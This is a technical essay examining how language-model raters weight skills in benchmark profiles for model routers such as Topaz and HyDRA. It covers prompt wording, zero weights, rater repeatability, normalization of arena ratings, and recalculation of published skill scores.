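The distance between two profiles is the amount of weight that would have to move to turn one into the other, $d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |w_s - w'_s|$. Topaz's profiles of GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are .15 apart. If the name and the items give profiles of GPQA Diamond that are also .15 apart, then changing the evidence alters the profile as much as switching between those two benchmarks. Each rating needs several repeats, because a model may give different weights to the same prompt. The items-only rating also needs several samples of items, to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of which items were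 sampled. With ten benchmarks and five repeats, this comes to 200 ratings, which is still a small job.

No one appears to have published such a comparison for skill profiles. In the closest test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, had GPT-5.5 predict a model's score on a benchmark from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points with the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 points with both hidden. The names helped, but the result doesn't show how much the benchmark names contributed.

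There is better evidence that descriptions are informative even without the test's name. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, removed dataset names and results from descriptions of tests and had GPT-5 predict how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. On results published after GPT-5's training data ended, its predictions correlated at .62 with the real scores. Its average error was 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average. Memory of the results can't easily explain this. However, predicting a score mostly requires judging difficulty, and a rater could judge difficulty well but still divide the weights badly.

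The study also used descriptions edited to hide each benchmark's identity. The team checked 60 of them, and 59 gave no sign of the dataset's name. But the edits also removed some useful details, so a rating based only on the description may look worse than it should. The team also found that GPT-5's built-in web search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so a builder should turn search off.

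Example items are harder to disguise than descriptions, because the rater may recognize a well-known question even when its source isn't given. One solution is to write new items of the same kind, and another is to include a benchmark released after the rater's training data ended.

Even if the name alone and the items alone give the same profile, the rater may have ignored the items in the full prompt, or its memory may be accurate. Swapping the names would help distinguish these explanations, as it did in Halterman and Keith's study. For example, the builder could present MATH-500 items under the name "SWE-bench Verified". A rater that used the items would still give most weight to mathematics, while one that relied on the name would give much of it to code generation and tool use.

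## Setting the weights and the zeros

Once the rater has the evidence, it decides which skills count and divides the weight among them. Okamoto and colleagues print the prompt for this step, leaving out only the skill definitions. The prompt helps readers distinguish the Topaz rater's own judgments from choices the instructions encouraged.

### Topaz's prompt and weights

The prompt gives the rater four steps:

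1. Find the dominant skills. A benchmark may test others too, but the rater should concentrate on those that matter most for doing well.
2. Divide a total weight of 1 among the eight skills according to their importance.
3. Give exactly zero to any skill that is not "required or measured". The rater should "be aggressive" about this, since "most benchmarks involve only 2–4 skills".
4. Justify each non-zero weight in one sentence.

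These are the weights that came out, with dashes for zeros:

| Benchmark | Math | Logic | Code | Tools | Facts | Writing | Instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextArena | – | .15 | – | – | .15 | .35 | .35 | – |
| SearchArena | – | – | – | .30 | .20 | .20 | – | .30 |
| BFCL v4 | – | .15 | – | .70 | – | – | .15 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | .40 | .30 | .30 | – | – | – | – |
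| LiveCodeBench | .10 | .30 | .50 | – | – | – | .10 | – |
| MMMU | .30 | .30 | – | – | .40 | – | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | .20 | .45 | – | – | .35 | – | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | .30 | .30 | – | – | .40 | – | – | – |
| MATH-500 | .70 | .30 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| AIME 2024 | .70 | .30 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

TextArena ranks models by people's votes on their answers to open-ended requests, and BFCL v4 tests whether models call software functions correctly.

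The smallest nonzero weight is .10, and every weight is a multiple of .05, although the prompt doesn't require round numbers. The rater evidently worked in coarse steps, so a difference of .05 between two weights means little.

The paper doesn't include the rater's one-sentence justifications. Readers could have checked a reason such as "many of the physics questions need a calculation" against the items, although it wouldn't explain why mathematics got .20 in GPQA Diamond rather than .30. In the version of the prompt for subtasks, the rater writes all the weights before the reasons. A language model produces its answer from left to right, so reasons that come last may only justify numbers it has already chosen, and a builder should ask for the reasons first.

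### What a weight can mean

Okamoto and colleagues don't define "importance", and it could mean at least four things. Suppose a test has 100 items. All of them require reading, 20 also require arithmetic, and another 10 require expert knowledge of tax law. Three models take the test. All three read perfectly, fail the tax items and get the other 70 items right. They get 20, 10 and 0 of the arithmetic items right, so their scores are 90, 80 and 70.

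| Possible meaning of a weight | Reading | Arithmetic | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items that need the skill | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| How much of the skill those items need | Basic | Moderate | Expert |
| Share of failures due to a lack of the skill | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the differences between models | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Two raters can both follow an instruction to weight skills by importance and still assign very different weights. A rater who counts items would give most of the weight to reading, while one who looks for what separates the models would give all of it to arithmetic and none to reading.

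A weight is easiest to check when it means the number of items that need a skill, because this only takes a table of items by skills like the one Arda and colleagues used. But a skill that every item needs may reveal little about the models. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had two language models rate the demands of nearly 20,000 items from 22 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5. Every item required language, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2.

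The team then simulated test-takers with known abilities to see whether their method could recover those abilities from the answers. When strengths could make up for weaknesses, the estimates correlated with the true values at .67 for language, which every item required, and at .89 for keeping track of objects, which only 36% of the items required. When the weakest ability mattered most, the correlation for language rose to .90. A skill that every item requires can therefore be hard to measure, but how hard depends on how abilities combine.

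Researchers have tried two ways of measuring how a lack of a skill affects results. In their design for BELLA, Okamoto and colleagues have the critic model judge how critical each missing skill was to a particular result. Kim and colleagues instead disable the parameters most closely associated with an ability and measure how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappears:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{P - P_{\text{disabled}}}{P - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

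Here $P$ is the model's normal accuracy, $P_{\text{disabled}}$ is its accuracy without the ability, and $P_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The weights don't have to add up to 1, and they can be negative. In one of the team's models, disabling quantitative reasoning slightly improved accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, so the weight for that ability was negative.

The two methods would give different results for reading in the example above. No model failed an item because of poor reading, so a critic would find nothing to report, but disabling reading would reduce every model's score to zero.

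Kim and colleagues' results also show that a measured profile can be far from what a rater would expect. Disabling any of the ten abilities lowered the score on GSM8K, and several had a larger effect than quantitative reasoning, even though the benchmark consists of grade-school mathematics problems. The exact values are doubtful because the accuracies in one of the paper's tables imply an impact of .04 for quantitative reasoning on GSM8K, while another table gives .06. The models were also small, and the parameters for one ability probably serve others too.

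How much a skill separates models depends on which models are in the comparison. If a fourth model knew tax law, tax law would separate the models even though the test hadn't changed. Topaz's rater can't judge this properly because the prompt has no field for models' results.

The phrase "required or measured" mixes these meanings. If a skill gets zero only when it is neither required nor measured, reading keeps its weight in the example, but if failing either condition is enough, reading gets zero. The same question applies to instruction following in GPQA Diamond. Models have to finish with a set phrase, which takes some ability to follow instructions, but Topaz's weight for this skill is zero. The zero makes sense if nearly all models can do this, though the rater may also have overlooked the skill.

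For subtasks, Okamoto and colleagues use only the word "required", and they ask for the capabilities that most strongly determine success or failure. This suits a task, because a model that can't read a support ticket can't answer it, however many other models can. Benchmark weights have a different purpose, which is to turn differences in scores into differences in skill. For that, a skill should count only if differences in it change the scores. A builder could split the instruction into two questions:

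- Would a model that was weak in this skill lose marks?
- Are the models in the comparison likely to differ in it enough to affect their scores?

A skill that gets a yes to the first question and a no to the second should have a weight of zero, with a note explaining why.

### Dividing a total or rating each skill separately

For HyDRA, Garg and colleagues had a panel of language models rate each skill separately, and averaged the ratings for each skill and difficulty tier. The results for LiveCodeBench show what changes when weights have to add up to 1:

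| Tier | Reasoning | Code generation | Debugging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | .317 | .367 | .350 | 1.034 |
| Medium | .742 | .508 | .567 | 1.817 |
| Hard | .925 | .633 | .725 | 2.283 |
| Easy, scaled to 1 | .307 | .355 | .338 | 1 |
| Medium, scaled to 1 | .408 | .280 | .312 | 1 |
| Hard, scaled to 1 | .405 | .277 | .318 | 1 |

The panel gave code generation more weight in the hard tier (.633) than in the easy tier (.367). After scaling, its weight is lower in the hard tier (.277) than in the easy tier (.355), because the weight for reasoning rose faster between the tiers. Someone who saw only the scaled weights might conclude that hard programming problems need less skill at writing code than easy ones.

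Scaling also makes the medium and hard tiers look almost the same, with a distance of less than .01 between their scaled profiles. But in the separate ratings, the panel judged the hard problems more demanding in all three skills.

Topaz's identical profiles for MATH-500 and AIME 2024 may have the same cause. MATH-500 is a sample of high-school competition problems, while AIME is open only to people who scored in the top 5% of an earlier contest. Giving them the same weights may be right, since a harder test can need the same mixture of skills. But the mixture can change with difficulty, as it did between LiveCodeBench's easy and medium tiers, and weights in steps of .05 could be too coarse to show a modest change. Rating the demand level of each item would show the difference in difficulty directly.

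When skills are rated separately, a rater can mark every skill as important, and one rater's .6 may be another's .8, so the average depends partly on how generous the panel is. Making the weights add up to 1 removes differences in overall generosity and forces raters to choose, since giving one skill more weight leaves less for the others. A builder can still collect separate ratings and scale them afterwards if a calculation needs weights that add up to 1, but can't recover the original ratings from the scaled weights alone, because scaling removes their totals.

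Averaging can also hide disagreement within the panel. A mean of .50 could come from raters who all chose .50 or from a panel split evenly between 0 and 1. Garg and colleagues don't report which models were on the panel, how many there were, or how closely they agreed.

### Zeros

Zeroing stops irrelevant results from affecting a skill score. In Topaz, only TextArena and SearchArena have any weight on writing quality, with .35 and .20. Suppose the rater had also given writing .05 in each of the other eight benchmarks, because models always have to write an answer. Those eight weights would add up to .40 out of a new total of .95. Tests of mathematics, programming and science would then supply 42% of the writing score, and could change which model looks like the best writer. Instructing the rater to zero weights aggressively prevents this.

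However, a zero is a stronger claim than a small weight. A weight of .05 means that a benchmark is weak evidence about a skill, while a zero means that its results should not count. Summarization is an extreme case because SearchArena is its only benchmark. Any weight above zero gives the same scores, but a zero would leave Topaz with no summarization scores.

A zero is also harder to justify than a small weight. A rater can support a small weight by finding some items that need the skill, but a zero requires ruling the skill out in every item, including those the rater hasn't seen.

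Topaz's table has 49 zeros in its 80 cells, and the rater didn't have to give a reason for any of them. A zero could mean that:

- no item needs the skill
- the items need it, but all the models are good enough at it
- the items need it less than the dominant skills
- the rater counted it under another skill, or didn't notice it

The rater gave BFCL v4 a weight of zero on code generation and .70 on tool use. The zero is debatable because the benchmark tests function calls in several programming languages, which seems to require some code generation. The rater may have counted writing the call as part of tool use. If so, the zero is reasonable, but anyone who later changes the definition of tool use will need to know that the zero depends on it.

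The prompt also affects the number of zeros. Of Topaz's ten benchmarks, three have four non-zero weights, five have three, and two have two, all within the 2–4 range given in the rater's instructions. Okamoto and colleagues describe the profiles as "generally sparse", but this isn't a finding about benchmarks. The prompt for subtasks has a similar sentence about tasks, and all six subtasks in the customer-support workflow also have between two and four skills.

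People's answers depend on the instructions in the same way. Prunty and colleagues asked employees which capabilities their work activities needed. For each activity, an employee picked five from a list of 18 and divided 100 points among them, and the other 13 got zero. The limit of five kept the questionnaire to about half an hour, but it also forced the 13 zeros, so they aren't evidence that the work needs only five capabilities. The team averaged the answers of 410 employees, zeros included, so a capability that only a few people picked got a small weight.

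A builder could test how much the sentence about 2–4 skills matters by removing it, or changing it to "4–6 skills", and running the prompt again. If the number of non-zero weights changes with the instruction, many of the zeros come from the wording. It would be safer to leave the number out and have the rater first decide yes or no on each skill, with a reason each time, and then divide the weight among the remaining skills.

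In HyDRA, Garg and colleagues instead set zeros by rule. They give a benchmark a weight of zero for any skill it can't plausibly exercise, so that results from coding-only tests don't raise a model's tool-use score. They write that the coding suites count towards reasoning, code generation and debugging, and that τ²-Bench counts towards reasoning and tool use. But in their table of weights, SWE-Bench Verified also has a weight between .558 and .608 for tool use, depending on the tier.

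This discrepancy makes a large difference because the team also weights each suite by its overall importance, with .30 for SWE-Bench Verified and .10 for τ²-Bench. SWE-Bench Verified supplies 69% of the total weight on tool use under the table's figures, but none under the rule in the text. The table seems more plausible, since fixing a bug in a large codebase usually involves searching files and running tests, but anyone reproducing HyDRA's scores has to choose between the two.

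### Checking whether the weights are repeatable

Topaz's weights come from a single model, and Okamoto and colleagues report no repeat runs, no second rater and no comparison with human ratings. Another run of the same prompt might have given GPQA Diamond .35 for logic and .45 for facts.

Language models can be inconsistent when they rate the same thing twice. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models judge the same material three times and measured how well each agreed with itself, using Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' answers, alpha was .265 for Llama 3.1, .507 for DeepSeek-R1 and .563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Consistency also varied widely with what the models were judging. The models were judging text, so these figures may not apply to skill weights, but they are a good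 reason to run the prompt more than once.

A builder can start by running the same prompt five times with the same rater, changing the order of the skills each time in case the rater favours those at the top. *Rating Roulette* found no significant change in self-agreement between three runs and five, so more than five runs are probably unnecessary. The distances between the resulting profiles show how precise the weights are. If they are as large as .15, the distance between Topaz's profiles of GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the rater can't reliably tell those two benchmarks apart.

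The next step is to add at least two models from other developers. Agreement between raters needs a separate check because a model can give the same ratings every time and still differ from every other rater. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, examines stability and agreement separately for its model judges. To test stability, it ran one judge ten times on 200 examples per task. The remaining uncertainty was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

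Different models can also have consistent biases as raters. In a comparison by Prunty and colleagues, GPT-4o gave higher ratings for cognitive flexibility and Gemini 3 Flash gave higher ratings for general knowledge. The team averaged the two models' ratings. They dropped two of their 18 capabilities, one about attention and one about remembering to do things later, because the two models' ratings barely agreed. Averaging won't fix a skill that raters interpret differently, so it is better to rewrite its definition or remove it.

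People should rate the benchmarks too, even if the models agree, because consistent scores can still be wrong. For that reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) studied two small models that scored answers from 0 to 100 and measured their consistency over three runs separately from their agreement with human scores. For skill weights, three people who know the benchmarks could each rate all ten independently, using the same evidence as the models. With eight skills, each person would assign only 80 weights.

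Finally, the builder should publish the disagreement along with the average. Suppose three raters give these weights for GPQA Diamond:

| | Logic | Facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | .45 | .35 | .20 |
| Rater B | .30 | .50 | .20 |
| Rater C | .50 | .50 | 0 |
| Average | .42 | .45 | .13 |

Raters A and B disagree about how much logic and factual knowledge matter. Rater C disagrees with both of them about whether mathematics counts at all, and the average of .13 doesn't show this. It is better to decide first which skills get zero weight, using a rule chosen in advance. For example, a skill could get zero if most raters gave it zero, and otherwise keep its average weight, with all the weights then scaled to add up to 1. For each weight, the published profile should include the lowest and highest ratings and the number of raters who chose zero, so that readers can recalculate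 the skill scores with other plausible weights.

HyDRA has a human audit that could serve as a model for this, but it concerns users' requests to Copilot, not benchmark weights. Garg and colleagues had three people rate each request from 1 to 5 and explain their ratings, after practising on 200 examples with known answers. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements to produce one reference rating per skill. The team compared this reference with the estimates of HyDRA's small network, its predictor, and with a GPT-5.2 judge. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each comparison:

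| Skill | Between the human raters | Predictor and human reference | GPT-5.2 judge and human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | .48 | .46 | −.07 |
| Code generation | .52 | .31 | −.02 |
| Debugging | .60 | .53 | .26 |
| Tool use | .63 | −.04 | .25 |
| All ratings together | .64 | .40 | .24 |

The overall figure of .64 for the human raters is higher than the figure for any single skill. Garg and colleagues calculated it from all the ratings at once, not by averaging the four skill figures, so it also reflects agreement that some skills generally matter more than others. The separate figures are therefore more useful for judging whether people can rate a particular skill.

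The judge's low figures are a reason for caution about using a language model as the only rater, although rating a single request is different from rating a benchmark. Garg and colleagues report no human check of the panel's benchmark weights.

Tool use shows why an overall figure isn't enough. The human raters agreed with each other most on this skill, but the predictor's agreement with them was no better than chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the need for tools at .28 on average, while the predictor put it at .13. The predictor did slightly better at ranking the requests, with a correlation of .22, and most of the problem was with requests in languages other than English. Garg and colleagues argue that a constant error of this kind has little effect on routing, because they adjust the models' capability scores to the predictor's range. But HyDRA gives tool use the largest weight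 of the four skills when it matches requests to models, and the team suggests reducing that weight until the predictor improves.

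## Turning benchmark profiles into skill scores for models

Once every benchmark has a profile, a builder can combine the profiles with benchmark results to estimate how good each model is at each skill. Topaz and HyDRA both do this with weighted sums but put the results on a common scale in different ways.

### Topaz's average

Topaz first divides each score by the best score on the same benchmark. Mistral Small 3.1 scored 44.19% on GPQA Diamond and the best score was 91.67%, so its normalized score is .482. The skill score is a weighted average of these normalized scores:

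$$C_{m,s} = \frac{\sum_b w_{b,s}\,\tilde S_{m,b}}{\sum_b w_{b,s}}, \qquad \tilde S_{m,b} = \frac{S_{m,b}}{S_b^{\max}}$$

Here $S_{m,b}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $S_b^{\max}$ is the best score on that benchmark, and $w_{b,s}$ is the benchmark's weight on skill $s$. For code generation, only SWE-bench Verified (.30) and LiveCodeBench (.50) have weight. A model with normalized scores of .90 and .80 on them would get a skill score of (.30 × .90 + .50 × .80)/.80 = .84.

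Dividing by the total weight puts all eight skills on the same scale, but it hides how much evidence supports each score. Logic has a total weight of 2.65 from nine benchmarks, and the largest contributor, GPQA Diamond, supplies only 17% of it. Code generation has a total weight of .80, and LiveCodeBench supplies 63% of it, so one unusual result on LiveCodeBench can change the score a lot.

### HyDRA's rescaling

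HyDRA multiplies each skill weight by the suite's overall importance, which is .30 for each of the three coding suites and .10 for τ²-Bench. Where a suite has difficulty tiers, the medium tier counts twice as much as the easy one, and the hard tier four times as much. The raw score of model $m$ on skill $k$ is

$$r_{m,k} = \sum_b \alpha_b\,\omega_{b,k}\,s_{m,b}$$

where $\alpha_b$ is the importance of the benchmark or tier, $\omega_{b,k}$ is its weight on the skill, and $s_{m,b}$ is the share of problems that the model solved. HyDRA then rescales the raw scores within the pool of models it can choose from. If $r_k^{\min}$ and $r_k^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest raw scores in the pool, the final score is

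$$c_{m,k} = \text{low}_k + (\text{high}_k - \text{low}_k)\,\frac{r_{m,k} - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

The weakest model in the pool gets $\text{low}_k$ and the strongest gets $\text{high}_k$. These limits come from the requirement scores that HyDRA's predictor assigns to real requests, so that the router can compare a model's skill scores with a request's requirement scores.

Unlike Topaz, HyDRA doesn't divide by the total weight on the skill, so its raw scores can't be compared across skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a raw score of .39 for reasoning and .16 for tool use, mainly because the total weight is .67 on reasoning and only .26 on tool use. Dividing by these totals would give .57 and .62, which would make tool use look like the stronger skill.

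The missing division makes no difference to the final scores, however. Suppose the team divided every model's raw score on a skill by the same total $D$. The lowest and highest raw scores would shrink by the same factor, and $D$ would cancel:

$$\frac{r/D - r^{\min}/D}{r^{\max}/D - r^{\min}/D} = \frac{r - r^{\min}}{r^{\max} - r^{\min}}$$

The disadvantage of rescaling is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the pool. GPT-5.4 mini gets .02 for tool use because it is the weakest of the five, although it completes 62.9% of τ²-Bench's retail conversations. If the pool also included the older GPT-5-mini, which does worse, GPT-5.4 mini's score would rise to about .22. Topaz's scores also depend on other models, but less so, because a new record on a benchmark lowers every other model's normalized score by the same proportion.

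### Ratings are not percentages

Dividing by the best score makes sense only if zero on the scale means no success at all. GPQA Diamond doesn't meet this condition, because random guessing scores about 25%, which normalizes to .27. Subtracting 25 points from both Mistral's score and the best score before dividing would lower Mistral's normalized score from .48 to .29.

The problem is worse for TextArena and SearchArena, which rank models by people's votes. *Search Arena* (2025), the paper that introduced SearchArena, fits a statistical model to the votes and converts the results to the scale of Elo ratings, which chess also uses. On this scale, the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

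$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The general level of the ratings is a matter of choice. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, a leaderboard multiplies each model's estimated strength by a constant and adds an "initial rating". Adding the same number to every rating changes none of the predicted votes, but it does change the ratios that Topaz uses:

| Ratings of the two models | Normalized score of the weaker | Expected win rate of the stronger |
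|---|---|---|
| 281 and 481 | .584 | 76% |
| 1281 and 1481 | .865 | 76% |
| 2281 and 2481 | .919 | 76% |

Topaz's best TextArena rating is 1481, so the middle row applies. The other rows are plausible too, because researchers use different starting points. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which has models design robots that fight each other, centres its ratings on 1000. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, centre theirs on 1500 and note that "only differences are meaningful".

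At the current level of arena ratings, a model that loses three votes out of four to the best model still gets a score of about .87. On GPQA Diamond, Mistral gets .48 because it answers about half as many questions correctly as the best models. A weight of .35 therefore separates models much less on an arena than on GPQA Diamond.

One solution is to subtract the lowest rating before dividing, as HyDRA does with its raw scores. This cancels any constant added to all the ratings. Another is to convert each rating into an expected win rate against a fixed reference model. If the reference is the model rated 1481, the model rated 1281 should win 24% of the votes. Dividing by the 50% that the reference would get against itself gives .48. This result depends on the choice of reference but not on the rating scale's starting point.

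The builder should convert each arena's ratings separately. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that ratings from different arenas "cannot simply be subtracted", so a rating of 1200 on TextArena may not mean the same thing as 1200 on SearchArena.

### A skill score from a single benchmark

Topaz's summarization scores are rescaled SearchArena ratings, so a reader can compare them with the originals. Arena (2026), the site that runs both arenas, lists 19 models on its SearchArena leaderboard of 29 January 2026. The top rating is 1224, which Topaz also uses as the best score.

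| Model | Summarization score in Topaz | Rating that gives this score | Entry on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .996 | 1219 | A Google model |
| GPT-5.2 | .995 | 1218 | An OpenAI model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .963 | 1179 | An Anthropic model |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .817 | 1000 | None |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | .817 | 1000 | None |

Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3.1, in the last two rows, appear to have had no SearchArena ratings and received a default of 1000. No other whole-number rating gives .817 when divided by 1224. The leaderboard has no models from Meta or Mistral, and its lowest rating is 1008. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists no additions from either company to SearchArena in February, when Okamoto and colleagues collected their scores. This is an inference, because their paper doesn't mention a default.

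If it is right, Topaz has no evidence about how well these two models summarize. A rating of 1000 would be the lowest on the leaderboard, but division turns it into a respectable .817. That score also affects other skills, since SearchArena accounts for 36% of the weight on writing quality, 23% on tool use and 13% on factual knowledge. Without SearchArena, Mistral's tool-use score would fall from .544 to .462 and Llama's from .504 to .410.

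A builder should leave a missing result out of both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. Llama and Mistral would then have no summarization score, and the router would need a rule for that case, such as never choosing an untested model for a task that depends heavily on the missing skill.

SearchArena tests versions of the other three models that can search the web, such as "claude-opus-4-5-search", so their ratings reflect the search system as well as the model. Gemini's one-point lead over GPT-5.2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty of six or seven points that Arena reports for each rating.

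### The factor of 0.2

Topaz multiplies the models' skill scores by 0.2 before comparing them with tasks. If a task has complexity $k$ and requires skill $s$ with weight $R_s$, a model gets full credit for the skill when its score is at least $k \times R_s$, and partial credit otherwise. The most demanding requirement in the customer-support workflow is logic in technical diagnosis, at .95 × .40 = .38. The lowest logic score among the five models is Mistral's, at .578. Without the 0.2 factor, all five models would get a perfect match on all six subtasks, and there would be no reason to pay for a better one.

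Okamoto and colleagues explain that benchmarks test the upper limits of models, while most practical tasks are easier. That supports making some adjustment, but it seems to support raising the models' scores relative to the tasks rather than lowering them. They chose the adjustment value by hand after trying nine values between .1 and 1. They say they took the smallest value that separated the models without giving more than one of them a perfect match on any task.

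The chosen value, 0.2, doesn't satisfy this rule, because all five models still tie with perfect matches on ticket classification and on the escalation summary. A value of 0.1, which the team also tried, would break both ties. It would also move ticket classification from Mistral to Gemini 3 Pro at the balanced setting of cost and quality.

The factor also means that Mistral's SearchArena rating, which may be a default, can affect its credit. The escalation summary requires .30 × .50 = .15 for summarization, and Mistral has .2 × .817 = .163, so it gets full credit. It would not if its normalized SearchArena score were below .75.

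### Blurring

A weighted average also mixes the skills together. Suppose benchmark A has weights of .7 on logic and .3 on facts, and benchmark B has .3 and .7. A model has perfect logic and no factual knowledge, so its true skills are (1, 0). If each benchmark score is the weighted sum of the two skills, the model gets .7 on A and .3 on B. Topaz's formula then gives:

- logic: .7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = .58
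- facts: .3 × .7 + .7 × .3 = .42

The largest possible difference between the two skill scores has shrunk to 0.16. The model gets credit for facts because some of the weight on facts comes from benchmarks where good logic raises the score.

The same calculation shows how much blurring to expect in Topaz. The table shows how much of each skill score would come from the skill itself if the published weights were exactly right and each benchmark score were a weighted sum of skills.

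| Score | Share from the skill itself | Largest share from another skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 53% | Logic, 31% |
| Tool use | 52% | Logic, 17% |
| Code generation | 43% | Logic, 34% |
| Factual knowledge | 34% | Logic, 28% |
| Logical reasoning | 32% | Mathematics, 27% |
| Writing quality | 30% | Instruction following, 22% |
| Summarization | 30% | Tool use, 30% |
| Instruction following | 26% | Writing quality, 20% |

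Even with perfect weights, then, only about a third of the logic score would reflect logic. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro's eight scores all lie between .953 and .999. Blurring the skills together makes specialist models look like all-rounders, which makes it harder for a router to find them.

With two benchmarks and two skills, it is possible to undo the blurring by solving the equations:

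$$\text{logic} = 1.75A - .75B, \qquad \text{facts} = 1.75B - .75A$$

Putting in .7 and .3 gives back (1, 0). But benchmark scores contain random error, and the large coefficients magnify it. If the errors on A and B are independent and equally large, the error in each skill score is $\sqrt{1.75^2 + .75^2} = 1.90$ times as large as the error in a single benchmark score. Averaging instead reduces the error to .76 times that of a single benchmark score, but each skill score then mixes the two skills.

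For Topaz, solving the equations would be much worse. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 have the same profile, and so do MMMU and MMLU-Pro, which leaves eight different profiles for eight skills. That is just enough to solve for all of them, but the solution for logic is

$$\text{logic} = 4.67\,G - 4.08\,P + .42\,Q$$

where $G$ is the normalized GPQA Diamond score, $P$ is the average for MMMU and MMLU-Pro, and $Q$ is the average for the two mathematics benchmarks. The coefficients are so large because GPQA Diamond's profile is close to that of MMMU and MMLU-Pro, so a small difference between their results has to stand for a large difference in logic. With only 198 questions, chance alone gives Mistral's normalized GPQA score a standard error of about .04, which would become .18 in the logic score. Errors in the weights would add to this.

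More benchmarks with distinct profiles would help, because the equations would then have smaller coefficients. Until then, averaging is safer, as long as nobody takes a small gap between two of a model's skill scores as proof that it is equally good at both.

### Nominal and effective weights

A benchmark's nominal weight is the weight the builder assigns to it. Its effective weight is how much of the difference between models' skill scores comes from that benchmark. If all models score the same on a benchmark, its effective weight is zero, whatever its nominal weight.

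A benchmark's nominal weight on a skill can differ widely from its share of a model's shortfall from 1. Mistral scores .704 on factual knowledge. GPQA Diamond has 23% of the nominal weight for that skill but accounts for 41% of Mistral's shortfall, while TextArena has 10% of the weight and accounts for only 3%. Mistral's writing score implies a TextArena rating of about 1338, which is .90 when divided by 1481, so TextArena adds little to the shortfall.

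For a whole group of models, the usual formula for the effective weight of benchmark $b$ is

$$\varepsilon_b = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w_b x_b,\; y)}{\operatorname{var}(y)}, \qquad y = \sum_b w_b x_b$$

where $x_b$ is the models' scores on the benchmark and $y$ is their total on the skill. The effective weights add up to 1. They can be negative if a benchmark tends to favour the models that do badly overall.

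*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces this formula to psychology research from the 1960s and applies a related measure to six indices that rank countries and universities. A component's nominal weight hardly ever matched its actual influence. One reason is that some components vary more than others, and dividing by the highest score, as Topaz does, doesn't correct this.

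Another reason is that the components can be correlated. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, after scaling all three to have equal variance. If teaching and administration correlate at .7 with each other but not at all with publications, each shares 66% of its variance with the total, while publications share 23%. Topaz's two mathematics benchmarks probably reinforce each other in the same way, because a model that does well on one set of competition problems is likely to do well on the other.

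Dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation would remove the differences in spread, but with only five models, one new model can considerably change a standard deviation, and with it every skill score. Changing the nominal weights may not work either, because in many of the six indices no set of non-negative weights would have given the components their intended influence. It is simpler to calculate the effective weights and publish them next to the nominal ones.

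### Recalculating HyDRA's tool-use scores

HyDRA's tool-use scores are a good test case because Garg and colleagues publish the benchmark results, the weights and the final scores. Recalculating the scores also shows whether the team used the rule in the text, which excludes SWE-Bench Verified from tool use, or the table, which gives it 69% of the nominal weight.

In the table below, the first two columns of numbers show how many points out of 100 each suite adds to a model's raw score. The recalculated scores use the published limits of .02 and .43.

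| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | τ²-Bench | Recalculated score | Published score | Score without SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.13 | 5.88 | .43 | .43 | .43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.63 | 5.34 | .28 | .28 | .29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.46 | 5.37 | .13 | .12 | .30 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 9.40 | 4.30 | .11 | .10 | .02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.67 | 4.39 | .02 | .02 | .04 |

The recalculated scores match the published ones to within .01, about the difference rounding would produce. Without SWE-Bench Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 would score .30 instead of .12. The team therefore seems to have used the weights in its table rather than the rule in its text.

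SWE-Bench Verified has less influence than its nominal weight. It accounts for about half (1.46 points) of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 2.95-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini in the raw score, and the covariance formula also gives it an effective weight of 50% across the five models. The models' results differ more on τ²-Bench. In the retail conversations, for example, they range from 59.7% to 81.6%, compared with 67.4% to 71.3% on the middle tier of SWE-Bench Verified.

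Half is still enough to affect the ranking. Following the rule in the text would put Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly above GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 mini slightly above GPT-5.3 Codex. Haiku's score would also more than double, which could change how HyDRA routes a request.

Suppose a request needs a tool-use score of .25 and almost no other skill. Haiku's published score falls .13 short. HyDRA multiplies this by tool use's routing weight of 1.29, which gives a weighted shortfall of .17. If the permitted shortfall is .05, one of the settings that Garg and colleagues report, Haiku isn't eligible and the request goes to a model that charges more than twice as much per token. If Haiku's score were .30, it would get the request.

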